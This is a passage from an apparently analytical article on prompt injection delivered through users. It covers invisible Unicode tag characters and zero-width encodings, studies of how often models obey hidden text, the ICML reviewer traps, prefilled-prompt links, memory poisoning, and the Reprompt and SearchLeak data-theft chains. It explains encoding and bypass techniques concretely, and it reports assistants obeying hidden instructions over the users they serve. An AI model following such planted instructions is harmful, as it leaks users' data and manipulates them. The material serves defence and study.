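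Greshake and colleagues described a typical jailbreak as a prompt that sets up an imaginary scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions, or pretends to switch on a "developer mode". The person typing wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse. OWASP's 2025 edition similarly defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

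Many user-delivered payloads don't need to do this. Samoilenko's payload was an instruction for ChatGPT to add an image to its reply, which is an ordinary request. Another of CrowdStrike's examples is an instruction to copy a user's outgoing business emails to an outside address. An assistant might properly do that for someone who wanted copies sent to their accountant. The action becomes harmful because the user didn't ask for it and the address belongs to an attacker.

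A safety rule about content often doesn't help against these attacks. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon no matter who asks, so it doesn't need to know who wrote the request. But an assistant has to forward email for the user and refuse to forward it for the attacker, even when both requests use the same words and arrive in the same message, so a model could be extremely hard to jailbreak and still get this wrong.

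Manipulated answers are another example. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected prompt could make a search assistant hide certain sources or include undisclosed advertisements. A summary that leaves out one newspaper contains nothing dangerous, and a user could legitimately ask for it. The omission is still an attack if a stranger arranged it and the user believes the summary is complete.

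The label also affects who has to act. OWASP suggests that developers can reduce prompt injection by writing system prompts and checking inputs, but that preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. If a company classifies a pasted payload as a jailbreak, the developer may wait for a better model, even though removing invisible characters or asking for confirmation before sending an email would have helped immediately.

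"Jailbreak" does fit some cases. A payload may need to break a safety rule before the model will do what the attacker wants, for example if the model normally refuses to collect identity numbers. A user might also copy a jailbreak from a forum without knowing that someone has added an instruction to leak the conversation. That user wants to break the model's rules, but is also the victim of whoever added the instruction.

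In 2023, OWASP called all direct prompt injection "jailbreaking", which makes it difficult to describe cases where the user was tricked. A general guide by CrowdStrike still gives jailbreaking as an example when it explains attacks through direct user prompts. That is accurate for many direct attacks, but it could easily lead readers to think the user is always responsible.

### Four cases and three tests

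The table applies the three tests to a jailbreak and to three attacks in which the user is the victim. It labels each attack "direct" or "indirect" according to each test alone.

| Case | Who wrote the instructions? | Which channel carried them? | What did the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak typed by its author | The user (direct) | The user turn (direct) | The user knew the text and wanted the result |
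| Pasted text with a hidden payload | A third party (indirect) | The user turn (direct) | The user knew they were pasting someone else's text, but not that it contained the payload |
| A prefilled-prompt link | A third party (indirect) | The user turn (direct) | It depends on whether the product showed the prompt before sending it, and whether the user read it |
| A malicious custom assistant | A third party (indirect, if either) | The system prompt (neither) | The user knew someone else had built the assistant, but probably not what its instructions were |

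Only the jailbreak gets the same label whether it is classified by who wrote the text or by how the text arrived. This helps explain why researchers could treat the two tests as one when they mostly studied users attacking chatbots. If the attacker is always the person typing, there is no reason to apply the tests separately.

Pasted text and prefilled links divide the tests in the same way, because a third party writes the instructions but they arrive in the user turn. The two cases differ mainly in what the user had a chance to see. A person can read every visible word of a text and still paste invisible characters along with it. A prefilled prompt may stay in view until the user chooses to send it, or it may run as soon as the page opens. The terms "direct" and "indirect" can't express this difference, even when carefully defined.

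The malicious custom assistant is the hardest case to classify. Its builder writes the system prompt, which is neither user input nor retrieved content. Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who rewrite the system prompt, so their scheme has no obvious place for a builder who was hostile from the start. The attack resembles indirect injection because a third party wrote the instructions and the user is the victim. But the model is following a builder whom the instruction hierarchy may rank above the user, rather than confusing data with instructions.

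Respan reports that OWASP now defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend. If that paraphrase is right, the definition, read literally, excludes malicious custom assistants, because the maker of one is in a sense its developer and intends the harm. The exception would be if "developer" means the company that runs the platform. It may be more accurate to call such an assistant malicious software and keep "injection" for attacks that get instructions into a place where they don't belong.

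For pasted text and prefilled links, "indirect" better describes who attacked whom, and "direct" better describes which input the developer has to defend. If a report uses only one of these labels, it should also make clear that the user was unwitting. Otherwise "direct" suggests a malicious user, and "indirect" suggests that the assistant found the text by itself.

### Where social engineering comes in

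A user-delivered attack has at least two stages. The attacker first gets the user to hand over the payload, and the model then follows it. "Social engineering" can describe the first stage and "prompt injection", direct or indirect, the second, so both terms can apply to the same attack. Greshake and colleagues already combined them this way in 2023.

Social engineering and prompt injection can each occur without the other. LayerX's font page relied on deceiving a person and gave the model no instruction, while Miggo's calendar invitation made Gemini leak data without persuading anyone. An attack that tricks someone into pasting a prompt involves both, so a company can't rule out prompt injection by showing that the user was deceived.

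Sometimes even the first stage involves hardly any persuasion. Samoilenko's victim wanted to use a passage from a web page. A forum post that promises an astonishing answer to anyone who tries its prompt is much closer to an ordinary confidence trick. Both attacks put the attacker's text in the user turn, but "social engineering" describes the forum post much better.

CrowdStrike argues that the label "prompt injection" alone is too simple to explain an attack that combines several techniques, or to improve defenses against it. One incident may involve an indirect route, text that imitates the markers between messages, and unusual synonyms that get past a filter. The company's taxonomy appears to use codes beginning with IM for ways of delivering a payload and codes beginning with PT for ways of wording it. A pasted note could therefore have one code for delivery by an unwitting user and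 another for an instruction that stays inactive until a certain phrase appears.

The labels conflict when an organisation has to choose one, for example to decide whether a bug report is valid or to count incidents. For the 2026 list, OWASP's team collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, according to Respan. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten based on incident numbers alone, but it stayed first because the community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking. The project's leaders think the low count reflects how hard companies work to prevent these attacks. Labelling could also lower the count, since a case that a company closes as social engineering may never enter a vulnerability database as prompt injection. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

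The social engineering label could replace the prompt injection label in one situation. If a user reads a stranger's prompt, understands what it will do and sends it anyway because the stranger lied about the benefits, the model is carrying out a request the user really made, and it is difficult to say what was injected. The case for calling something prompt injection is stronger the less the user knew about the instructions, and strongest when the user could not see them.

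## Could the user have seen the instruction? Invisible characters in copied text

An attacker who hides an instruction in Unicode tag characters doesn't need a script like Samoilenko's to change what goes onto the victim's clipboard, because the instruction is already part of the text and is copied with it. Whether the assistant then follows the instruction varies widely between models and products, and two studies that measured this seem at first to contradict each other.

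### How a letter becomes invisible

Unicode is the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number, called a code point, so that computers can exchange text. Programmers usually write code points in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F as extra digits. A capital A, for example, is U+0041.

The Unicode Consortium added the tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, to its standard in 2001. Its *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that they were originally meant for tagging text internally where no markup language was available. For example, software could mark a passage as French without the reader seeing the mark. The consortium has since deprecated language tagging, but some flag emoji still need the characters, according to its *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*.

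The block mirrors ASCII, the old set of 128 codes that covers unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation. To turn an ASCII character into its invisible twin, one adds a fixed number to its code:

tag code point = ASCII code + 0xE0000

The "0x" only shows that the number is hexadecimal. Subtracting the same number recovers the original character. The word "tea" works out like this:

| Letter | ASCII code | Tag character | Bytes in a file |
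|---|---|---|---|
| t | 74 | U+E0074 | F3 A0 81 B4 |
| e | 65 | U+E0065 | F3 A0 81 A5 |
| a | 61 | U+E0061 | F3 A0 81 A1 |

Hardly any font has drawings for these characters. Software often shows an empty box when a drawing is missing, but Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* points out that Unicode's rule for programs that don't support tags is to "display any sequence of tag characters as invisible". The characters also leave no suspicious gap in the surrounding text.

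Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gave readers a file with the blog's name written in tag characters between two square brackets. The author saw only the brackets, but a program that lists code points showed 12 characters between them. Some readers instead saw a string of accented letters and symbols, apparently because their browsers had misidentified the file's encoding. The linguist Mark Liberman suggested in the comments that browsers would be safer if they always showed tag characters as gibberish.

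A language model receives tokens, which a program called a tokenizer makes from the underlying codes, so it doesn't depend on fonts. The last column of the table suggests how a model might recover the hidden word, since only the fourth byte changes from letter to letter. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* gives a similar explanation, in which the tokenizer splits each character into a tag part and an ordinary letter, and the model uses only the letter. Some tokenizers lose the letters, so their models can't read the text.

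### Riley Goodside and Johann Rehberger

The researcher Riley Goodside made the technique public on 11 January 2024. According to the security company Protect AI, his prompt consisted of a general question about some pasted text, the harmless-looking text, and an invisible ending made of tag characters. ChatGPT followed the instruction in the ending and used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make a picture, although the visible question contained no request for one.

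A few days later, Rehberger published a web tool, ASCII Smuggler, that can write and reveal hidden text. He also warned that people might copy, forward or approve text without knowing what it contained. Cisco worried about websites where people share useful prompts, since many users could copy a hidden instruction from a single popular post.

Goodside's picture did no harm, but Rehberger later used the same characters to steal an access key through Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how the invisible instructions made the agent search the developer's computer for the key and request a web address containing it, which sent the key to the attacker. Models often refused when Rehberger asked for the key directly, so he described what to search for more vaguely. He also found that a short visible phrase telling the agent to act made the attack considerably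 more reliable, so an attacker may have to leave a small part of the payload visible.

### Other invisible alphabets

Tag characters are the most convenient way to write invisible text, because each one stands for a letter. Zero-width binary is more laborious because it encodes each letter as eight invisible characters, using the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1. A 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters.

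Variation selectors can also hide text. These 256 Unicode characters are meant to change the appearance of the character before them, for instance by choosing between two forms of a symbol. After an ordinary letter, they change nothing on the screen (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*). Since a byte also has 256 possible values, each selector can stand for one byte of any hidden file or message.

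Models usually need more help with these two systems than with tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* says that models often take tag characters directly as instructions, whereas an attacker may have to explain other encodings or rely on the model's tools. According to TechSpot, the programmer Paul Butler found that most models seemed unlikely to try decoding variation selectors, but some succeeded when they could run code.

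### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow invisible text. The title refers to reversing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly can't. Marcus Graves, an independent researcher, wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to reply with a particular wrong word. He counted a reply as compliance only if it gave that word without the right answer.

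Graves hid each instruction in tag characters or in zero-width binary and tried four levels of help. At the first, he didn't tell the model that hidden text was present. At the second, he stated in the system prompt that certain code points contained a hidden instruction. At the third, he added the full rules for decoding them. At the fourth, he gave the same rules but made the hidden text more aggressive, with an order to ignore all previous instructions. He ran the tests through the companies' APIs, which programmers use to connect to the models, with and without a tool for running Python code. He graded 8,308 replies from five models.

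The table gives compliance rates. The two tool columns combine both encodings and all levels of help, and the two encoding columns combine the runs with and without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
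| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Tools made a large difference because they let a model write a short program to recover the hidden letters by subtraction, rather than work them out from its tokens. With tools and decoding help, Claude Opus 4 followed the instructions written in tag characters every time.

But these averages are weak evidence about pasted text, because three quarters of the cases with hidden text included help in the system prompt. Someone who plants text on a web page can't write the system prompt of a stranger's assistant. Without help or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no help, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode when asked, and the low ones as a measure of how readily they do it unprompted.

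An attacker could put the decoding rules in the visible part of the text, but then the user might notice them. Supplying the rules is easier for the builder of a malicious custom assistant, who writes the system prompt.

GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters, even with full rules and Python, but under the same conditions it followed those hidden in zero-width binary about 70% of the time. Graves suspected a difference in tokenizers. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 never received the tag characters. Rehberger had reported in 2025 that OpenAI removed them at the API level.

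The result for the more aggressive wording is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with it 59.6% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the milder wording. Graves thought forceful phrasing might trigger instruction-following. But the aggressive cases always came with full decoding rules, while the milder group seems to include the cases with no decoding help, and that difference alone could produce the gap. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the aggressive wording despite the extra help, so the evidence that they resist it is stronger.

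### SteganoPrompt

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes SteganoPrompt, a web tool that uses tag characters to add an invisible instruction to a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the model also receives the instruction to start its response with a reminder about honest work and end with a fixed code. The teacher can then search for the code in what the student hands in.

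This has the same structure as a user-delivered attack, and the researchers call the student an "unwitting courier".

They ran 12 trials per model, trying four assignments three times each, and finished by 31 July 2026. They tested Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the ordinary chat products. They rated a model "high" if the code appeared in every trial, "low" if it appeared in fewer than half, and "none" if it never did.

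Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 rated high, and so did Gemini's Pro models from 1.5 to 3.x, Grok 4 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's V3 models and Mistral's Codestral read the characters but rated low. Qwen2.5 72B apparently received the whole instruction and never acted on it. The latest GPT-5 rated none, as did Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral's Large and Medium models, and the characters seemed not to reach any of these models. The researchers inferred that OpenAI deletes the characters before they reach GPT-5, and they attributed the Llama and Mistral results to the tokenizer.

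Twelve trials are too few to show that a model with a "high" rating always follows the instruction. A model that follows it 80% of the time would still do so in all 12 trials in about one of every 15 sets of 12. The ratings also mix the researchers' own trials with companies' announcements and other people's security reports, and some cover several generations of a model. The high rating for GPT-4o may partly describe ChatGPT as it was when Goodside tested it in 2024. The paper's text also counts 13 configurations, six of which never produced the code, while its table lists 12, five of which never did. The text may count the small and large versions of Llama 3 as separate models, which would explain the difference.

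The researchers also tested whether the hidden text reaches the student intact. They sent a 256-byte payload through common programs, copied it out again and compared it with the original. It survived in Gmail, Outlook, Word, Google Docs, PDF text, Slack, Discord, Notion and the course platforms Canvas, Blackboard and Moodle. It did not survive in posts on X or in some versions of Apple Notes. The result for X seems to conflict with the 2025 report that Grok could pick up hidden text from posts there, unless X has since changed how it handles such text or Grok reads posts some other way. Attackers could therefore use almost any document that people share at work to carry a payload intact.

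### Sentences that protect the user

On 5 August 2026, the same researchers tested what a student could do using only the chat box. They put short protective instructions, or guards, around the pasted assignment and counted how often the code still appeared. Each cell in the table covers at most six trials.

| What the student added | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
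| Nothing | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| An order to ignore injected instructions | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| A statement that the pasted block was only data | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| The same statement, with limits on the reply's format | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A request to restate the assignment, then a new chat using the restatement | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Limits on the reply's format only | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

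The code appeared in only four of 51 trials across the three guards that specified where the model's instructions come from. Restating the assignment in a new chat worked every time because the restatement contained no tag characters for the model to follow.

The last row is more worrying because the two larger models mostly followed the invisible instruction even though the student had told them to add no reminders, closing lines or codes. In Grok's chat product, the displayed reasoning included the conflict between the two instructions and resolved it in favor of the invisible one. The researchers suggest that the larger models follow a specific instruction over a general rule about format. Asking for a clean, short answer therefore doesn't reliably protect a user from hidden instructions.

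Two newer models behaved differently in their chat products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never produced the code, which is consistent with ChatGPT removing the characters first. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instructions, declined to follow them, and alerted the user with a summary of them. The paper doesn't give the number of trials for either model, so these results can't be used to estimate rates.

Claude's warning is probably the best outcome for a user who pasted the text innocently. Deleting the characters also prevents the harm, but the user never learns that the source was hostile and may go back to it. However, the warning depends on the model detecting the hidden text and classifying it correctly every time, while a filter works the same way on every message.

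### Why the studies seem to disagree about Claude

Graves found that Claude models almost never followed invisible text unless the system prompt mentioned it. Aiersilan and colleagues gave the Claude family their highest rating even though no system prompt mentioned the text. Several differences between the experiments could explain this discrepancy.

The most important difference is probably what the payload asked for. Graves's hidden text told the model to give a wrong answer instead of the right one, so the model had to choose between the user's question and the hidden instruction. SteganoPrompt asks for a reminder and a closing line on top of the normal answer, so the model can follow both. The scoring widened the gap, because Graves didn't count replies that contained both answers, while Aiersilan and colleagues counted any reply in which the code appeared. If a Claude model answered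 the question and then also obeyed the hidden text, only Aiersilan and colleagues would have counted the reply.

The studies also used different interfaces. Graves used the API with default settings, while Aiersilan and colleagues used the chat products, where the company adds its own system prompt and may offer tools such as code execution. Graves's results show that tools can matter a lot. He placed the hidden text after the first word of the question, whereas SteganoPrompt puts it at the end by default. Some of the Claude versions also differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

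Attackers would benefit from copying the homework payload. An instruction to add an image or a link to an otherwise correct answer, as in Samoilenko's attack, doesn't conflict with anything the user asked for. Graves's low figures are therefore less reassuring than they look, at least for attacks of that kind.

The experiments also cast some doubt on Markopoulos's 2025 report that Claude, like ChatGPT and Copilot, appeared to remove tag characters. Rehberger wrote in the same year that Claude interpreted them, and Claude Opus 5 must have received the hidden instruction in order to summarize it. Aiersilan and colleagues note that the output shows no sign of hidden text whether the model ignores it or the product deletes it. Markopoulos may have seen Claude ignoring the characters, or Anthropic may have handled them differently in the product he tested.

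### The reviewers at ICML 2026

The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the largest known use of hidden instructions on people who paste or upload documents. ICML, a scientific conference, sends each submitted paper to other researchers for review. In 2026, one of its two policies allowed reviewers some help from language models, and the other allowed none. The strict policy applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

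The organizers hid instructions in the PDF of every paper for a language model to include two phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would hardly ever use both phrases by accident. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

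They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Of them, 398 were reviewing as a condition of having their own paper considered, and the conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

The organizers say only that the text was visible to a language model and not directly to a person reading the PDF, so these instructions may not have been in tag characters. The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which tested white text on a white page and fonts that draw one letter as another, similar to the font in LayerX's test. With one such font, the letters of "model" would appear on the page as "human". In the paper's experiments, an instruction to include an invented citation worked in 98.6%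 of reviews on average, and more than 94% of the marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. The ICML organizers' own tests, shortly before the submission deadline, had success rates above 80% for most models.

Rao and colleagues classify their method by who wrote the instruction, so they call it indirect prompt injection even though the reviewer personally gives the file to the assistant. If we treat it as a user-delivered attack, the reviewer is the user and the conference is the third party, although the conference was enforcing a rule rather than stealing anything.

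The case shows that the mechanism works outside the laboratory, on people who know a good deal about machine learning. It worked even though the method was public for almost the whole review period. The phrases were visible in the finished reviews, and hundreds of reviewers submitted those reviews anyway, so checking an assistant's output isn't a dependable defense either.

This case doesn't show how often a careful person would miss such an instruction. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users, those who upload the PDF and copy the reply straight into the form. The method missed anyone who noticed the hidden text or rewrote the review. The real number of violations was almost certainly higher than the number detected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, in which 22.5% of reviewers under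 the strict policy said they had used a language model. Some of them may never have given the model the paper, and the people who answered may not be typical.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid prompts in its papers later that year, and some reviewers did find them. One of them, the computer scientist Sören Auer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the text visible. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that he first recommended rejecting a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, but changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading about them online.

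His suspicion was reasonable. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes 17 preprints in which Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden requests for a positive review. A reviewer who uploaded one of those preprints would have delivered the authors' request to the assistant, which has no obvious way to tell an author's hidden instruction from an organizer's.

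### What a filter can remove

The direct remedy for tag characters is to delete everything from U+E0000 to U+E007F before the text reaches the model. This takes a line or two of code, and it works whatever the hidden text says because the model never receives it. Sourcegraph fixed Amp this way after Rehberger reported his attack in June 2025.

Which users a filter protects depends on where it sits. According to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, OpenAI's web app stopped processing the characters before its API did. Until the API caught up, users of other companies' products built on the same models lacked the protection ChatGPT users had, unless those companies had added their own filter. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* criticized Google in 2025 for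 leaving the problem in place at the model and API level, where it affected every application built on Gemini. A filter on the chat box alone would also miss hidden text in an uploaded document, a shared rules file or an installed skill.

Deleting the whole block breaks a few flag emoji. The flag of England, for instance, is a black flag emoji followed by tag characters that spell the region's code and a final character that ends the sequence. Without the tags, only a black flag remains. A filter that makes an exception for flags should keep only the few sequences that spell a recognized region's code. If it kept anything that followed a black flag, an attacker could put the payload there.

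Other invisible characters are harder to filter out because people need them. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, such as a family, and controls how letters join in some Indic scripts. If a filter deletes it, the family appears as separate people and some words in those scripts look wrong. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, which is also one of the two digits in Graves's binary code. Variation selectors determine whether some symbols appear as colored emoji or plain characters. The Unicode Consortium notes that invisible layout controls affect line breaks, the choice of letter shapes and the direction of text.

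There are many invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, in which 130 had no visible effect. The number depends on the program, since a character that is invisible in one editor may be visible in another.

Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages make instead of banning whole categories of characters. This seems sensible because a filter can catch 96 zero-width characters in a row without harming Persian text or family emoji, which never need so many. An attacker could spread the characters out, but each change makes the message harder for the model to decode, and models rarely decoded such text without help. The tag block deserves priority because models read it most easily and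 ordinary writing hardly uses it.

A character filter would not have stopped the ICML instructions if they consisted of ordinary letters in white or in a misleading font, as in the method they came from. This matters less for copied text, because a chat box normally drops the color and font of what people paste. White text from a web page therefore appears in the message like any other words, and the user can see it. Tag characters stay hidden after pasting. In an uploaded PDF, both kinds of text can stay hidden, because the user sees the page while the model receives the text extracted from it.

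### Looking before pasting

Samoilenko's advice to look at copied text before sending it doesn't work against tag characters, because they are invisible. A user who has read the text carefully may even feel safer than one who hasn't. Judging the source may not help either, because the text may come from a colleague who copied it in good faith.

Users can retype a short text, check it with a tool such as Rehberger's, or tell the assistant that the pasted part is only data. These defenses all require the user to suspect something first, whereas the company that runs the assistant can check every message for invisible characters.

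The advice still has some value when the payload is visible and the text is short. It helps less as the text gets longer, even without invisible characters. A person could in principle find one odd sentence in a forty-page contract, but people usually ask for a summary because they don't want to read all forty pages.

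## Does a click count as a request? Links that fill in the prompt

Most large assistants accept links that open a chat with a prompt already written, and whoever makes the link chooses the prompt. Unlike someone who pastes text into an assistant, a person who clicks such a link may not know that they are giving it any text.

A web address can end with a question mark and a list of named values, called parameters, which the site reads when the page opens. Search engines use a parameter for the search term, so a link can open a page of results. Assistants use one for the prompt and often name it "q". A link to Claude's website with "hello" as the value of q opens a new chat with "hello" in the text box. Companies offer this so that other websites and programs can build shortcuts.

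These links suit an attacker because the chat opens in the victim's browser, where the victim is usually already logged in, so the assistant can use their past chats and connected accounts. The link also leads to the assistant's real website. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag one such attack because its link went to a genuine microsoft.com address.

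### Filling in the prompt or sending it

Some products put the link's prompt in the text box and wait for the user to send it, while others send it as soon as the page opens. This design choice matters more than any other for this kind of attack. When a product sends the prompt automatically, the model receives it in the user turn as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter.

On the website for Anthropic's Claude, a link only put its prompt in the text box, according to *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report for the security company Oasis Security. But Claude Desktop, the app for computers, accepted links beginning with "claude://" and sent their prompts immediately. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* argues that prompts in links were tolerable only on the assumption that somebody would see and approve each one before it ran.

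Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT automatically sent prompts that a link had filled in. *Reprompt* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, found the same behavior in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' later reports *SearchLeak* (2026) and *RovoBlast* (2026) found it in Microsoft's search assistant for businesses and in Rovo, the assistant from the software company Atlassian.

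Copilot Personal needed a second repair. By the time of Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the q parameter alone only filled in the text box, but a link that added a second, undocumented parameter still sent the prompt. The researchers learned of this parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't send a prompt by itself. One of its explanations described the parameter and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

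| Product | What a link did when researchers tested it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude website | Filled in the prompt and waited | Still waits, and Anthropic fixed a flaw that hid part of the text |
| Claude Desktop | Sent the prompt | Waits, from version 1.1.2321 |
| ChatGPT website | Sent the prompt | Unclear, because Tenable says only that it worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings |
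| Copilot Personal | Sent the prompt | Microsoft patched the first method in January 2026 and the second in August |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Sent the prompt | Microsoft fixed the attack by June 2026 |
| Atlassian Rovo | Sent the prompt | Atlassian fixed the flaw by August 2026 |

### Fifty prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies already use these links on the public. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of links to AI assistants that its security researchers had seen in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and software.

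The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons or friendly-looking share links. The prompts typically asked the assistant to summarize a page, as the button promised, and then to remember the company as a trusted source or the best source on some subject. The most aggressive ones tried to put whole sales pitches into the assistant's memory. One prompt promoted a security company, and another promoted a site whose address people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

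According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. The companies needed little technical skill, because a free code package named CiteMET adds such buttons to a website, and plugins do the same. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as others have long sold ways to rank higher in search results.

Microsoft lists three routes by which an outsider's instructions can get into an assistant's memory. The user may click a link that contains a prompt, which is the route all 50 prompts used. The assistant may process a document, email or web page with instructions hidden in it. Or somebody may trick the user into pasting a prompt. Microsoft labels only this last route "social engineering". The distinction is slightly odd, because a button whose text describes only half of what it does also deceives the user.

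The study did not measure how often the prompts worked, though Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. It also doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Microsoft demonstrated one success, after which the assistant listed a fictional website among its saved memories as a trusted source. It also said several previously reported behaviors in Copilot no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a manipulated assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

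The figure of 31 companies is a poor guide to how common the practice is. The researchers looked only at links in email, so they would have missed website buttons whose links were never emailed. Microsoft also describes the prompts as running automatically after the click, which can't have been true of every assistant it names. On Claude's website, the request to remember the company would have stayed in the text box until the user pressed Enter, and a user who read it could have deleted it.

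### How one click can last for months

An assistant with a memory feature saves facts and preferences from one chat and gives them to the model in later ones. Tenable found that ChatGPT added the user's saved memories to the system prompt and considered them before each reply. A sentence from a button on a website can therefore end up beside OpenAI's instructions in every later conversation. Microsoft warns that the assistant then treats that sentence as a genuine user preference.

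*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, describes a web page that claims the user prefers to skip the second step of a login. The agent saves the claim as the user's preference and skips that step from then on. The user did not give the agent this page. A link that fills in the prompt gives the attacker a better starting point, because the request to remember something arrives in the user turn, just as the user's real requests do.

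The usual responses to a hacked account don't remove a planted memory. Varonis showed that a web page could write to Copilot's memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize the page, and said that the entry would remain after a password change, a forced logout or re-enrollment of the device. The user has to open the memory settings, recognize the entry as foreign and delete it. That is easy for someone who knows the entry is there, but the user may have clicked a button for a summary weeks earlier and received a good one.

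A planted memory may have less effect as other memories accumulate. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks on agents, tested attacks on memories that already contained plenty of ordinary conversation. The attacks still worked, but less well than without that history, mainly because the planted entries had to compete with others for retrieval. The benchmark didn't test links, and the result may not carry over to an assistant like the ChatGPT that Tenable examined. If the model receives the saved memories with every message, a planted entry has much less competition.

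Microsoft used MITRE's catalogues to classify these promotional links. It labelled the click on the button User Execution, the instructions in the link LLM Prompt Injection, and the lasting change a form of memory poisoning. The last two labels come from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Microsoft put the click and the prompt injection under "execution", the stage at which an attacker gets instructions to run. This fits because the attack needs a user to open the link and a model to follow its instructions.

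### Reprompt and the attacks that followed it

Varonis used a link to steal data from Copilot Personal in an attack it called Reprompt.

1. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's real address. The page opens in the victim's logged-in session and runs the attacker's prompt.
2. The prompt asks Copilot to put a personal detail, such as the user's name, into a web address on the attacker's server and then open that address. Copilot usually wanted a good reason to open an address, so the researchers presented the task as a puzzle about a picture of a bird.
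3. Copilot removes sensitive data from the address the first time. The researchers found that it didn't do so the second time, so the prompt tells it to carry out every action twice and compare the results.
4. The attacker's server replies with a new instruction, and Copilot follows it. In the demonstration, successive replies asked for the time, the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user and a summary of their last conversation.

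The victim saw a Copilot page open, but closing it at once would not have stopped the theft. Inspecting the link later would not have revealed what the attacker took, because most of the instructions came from the server. The user therefore delivered only the first instruction, by clicking the link, and Copilot fetched the rest on its own.

According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and it was patched on 13 January 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, was not vulnerable to Reprompt, but five months later Varonis published SearchLeak, a similar attack on that product's search page. The link contained a prompt instructing Copilot to search the victim's email and put the title of a message into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only once the reply was complete, after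 the browser had already requested the image. The page also allowed images only from approved sites, but these included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's.

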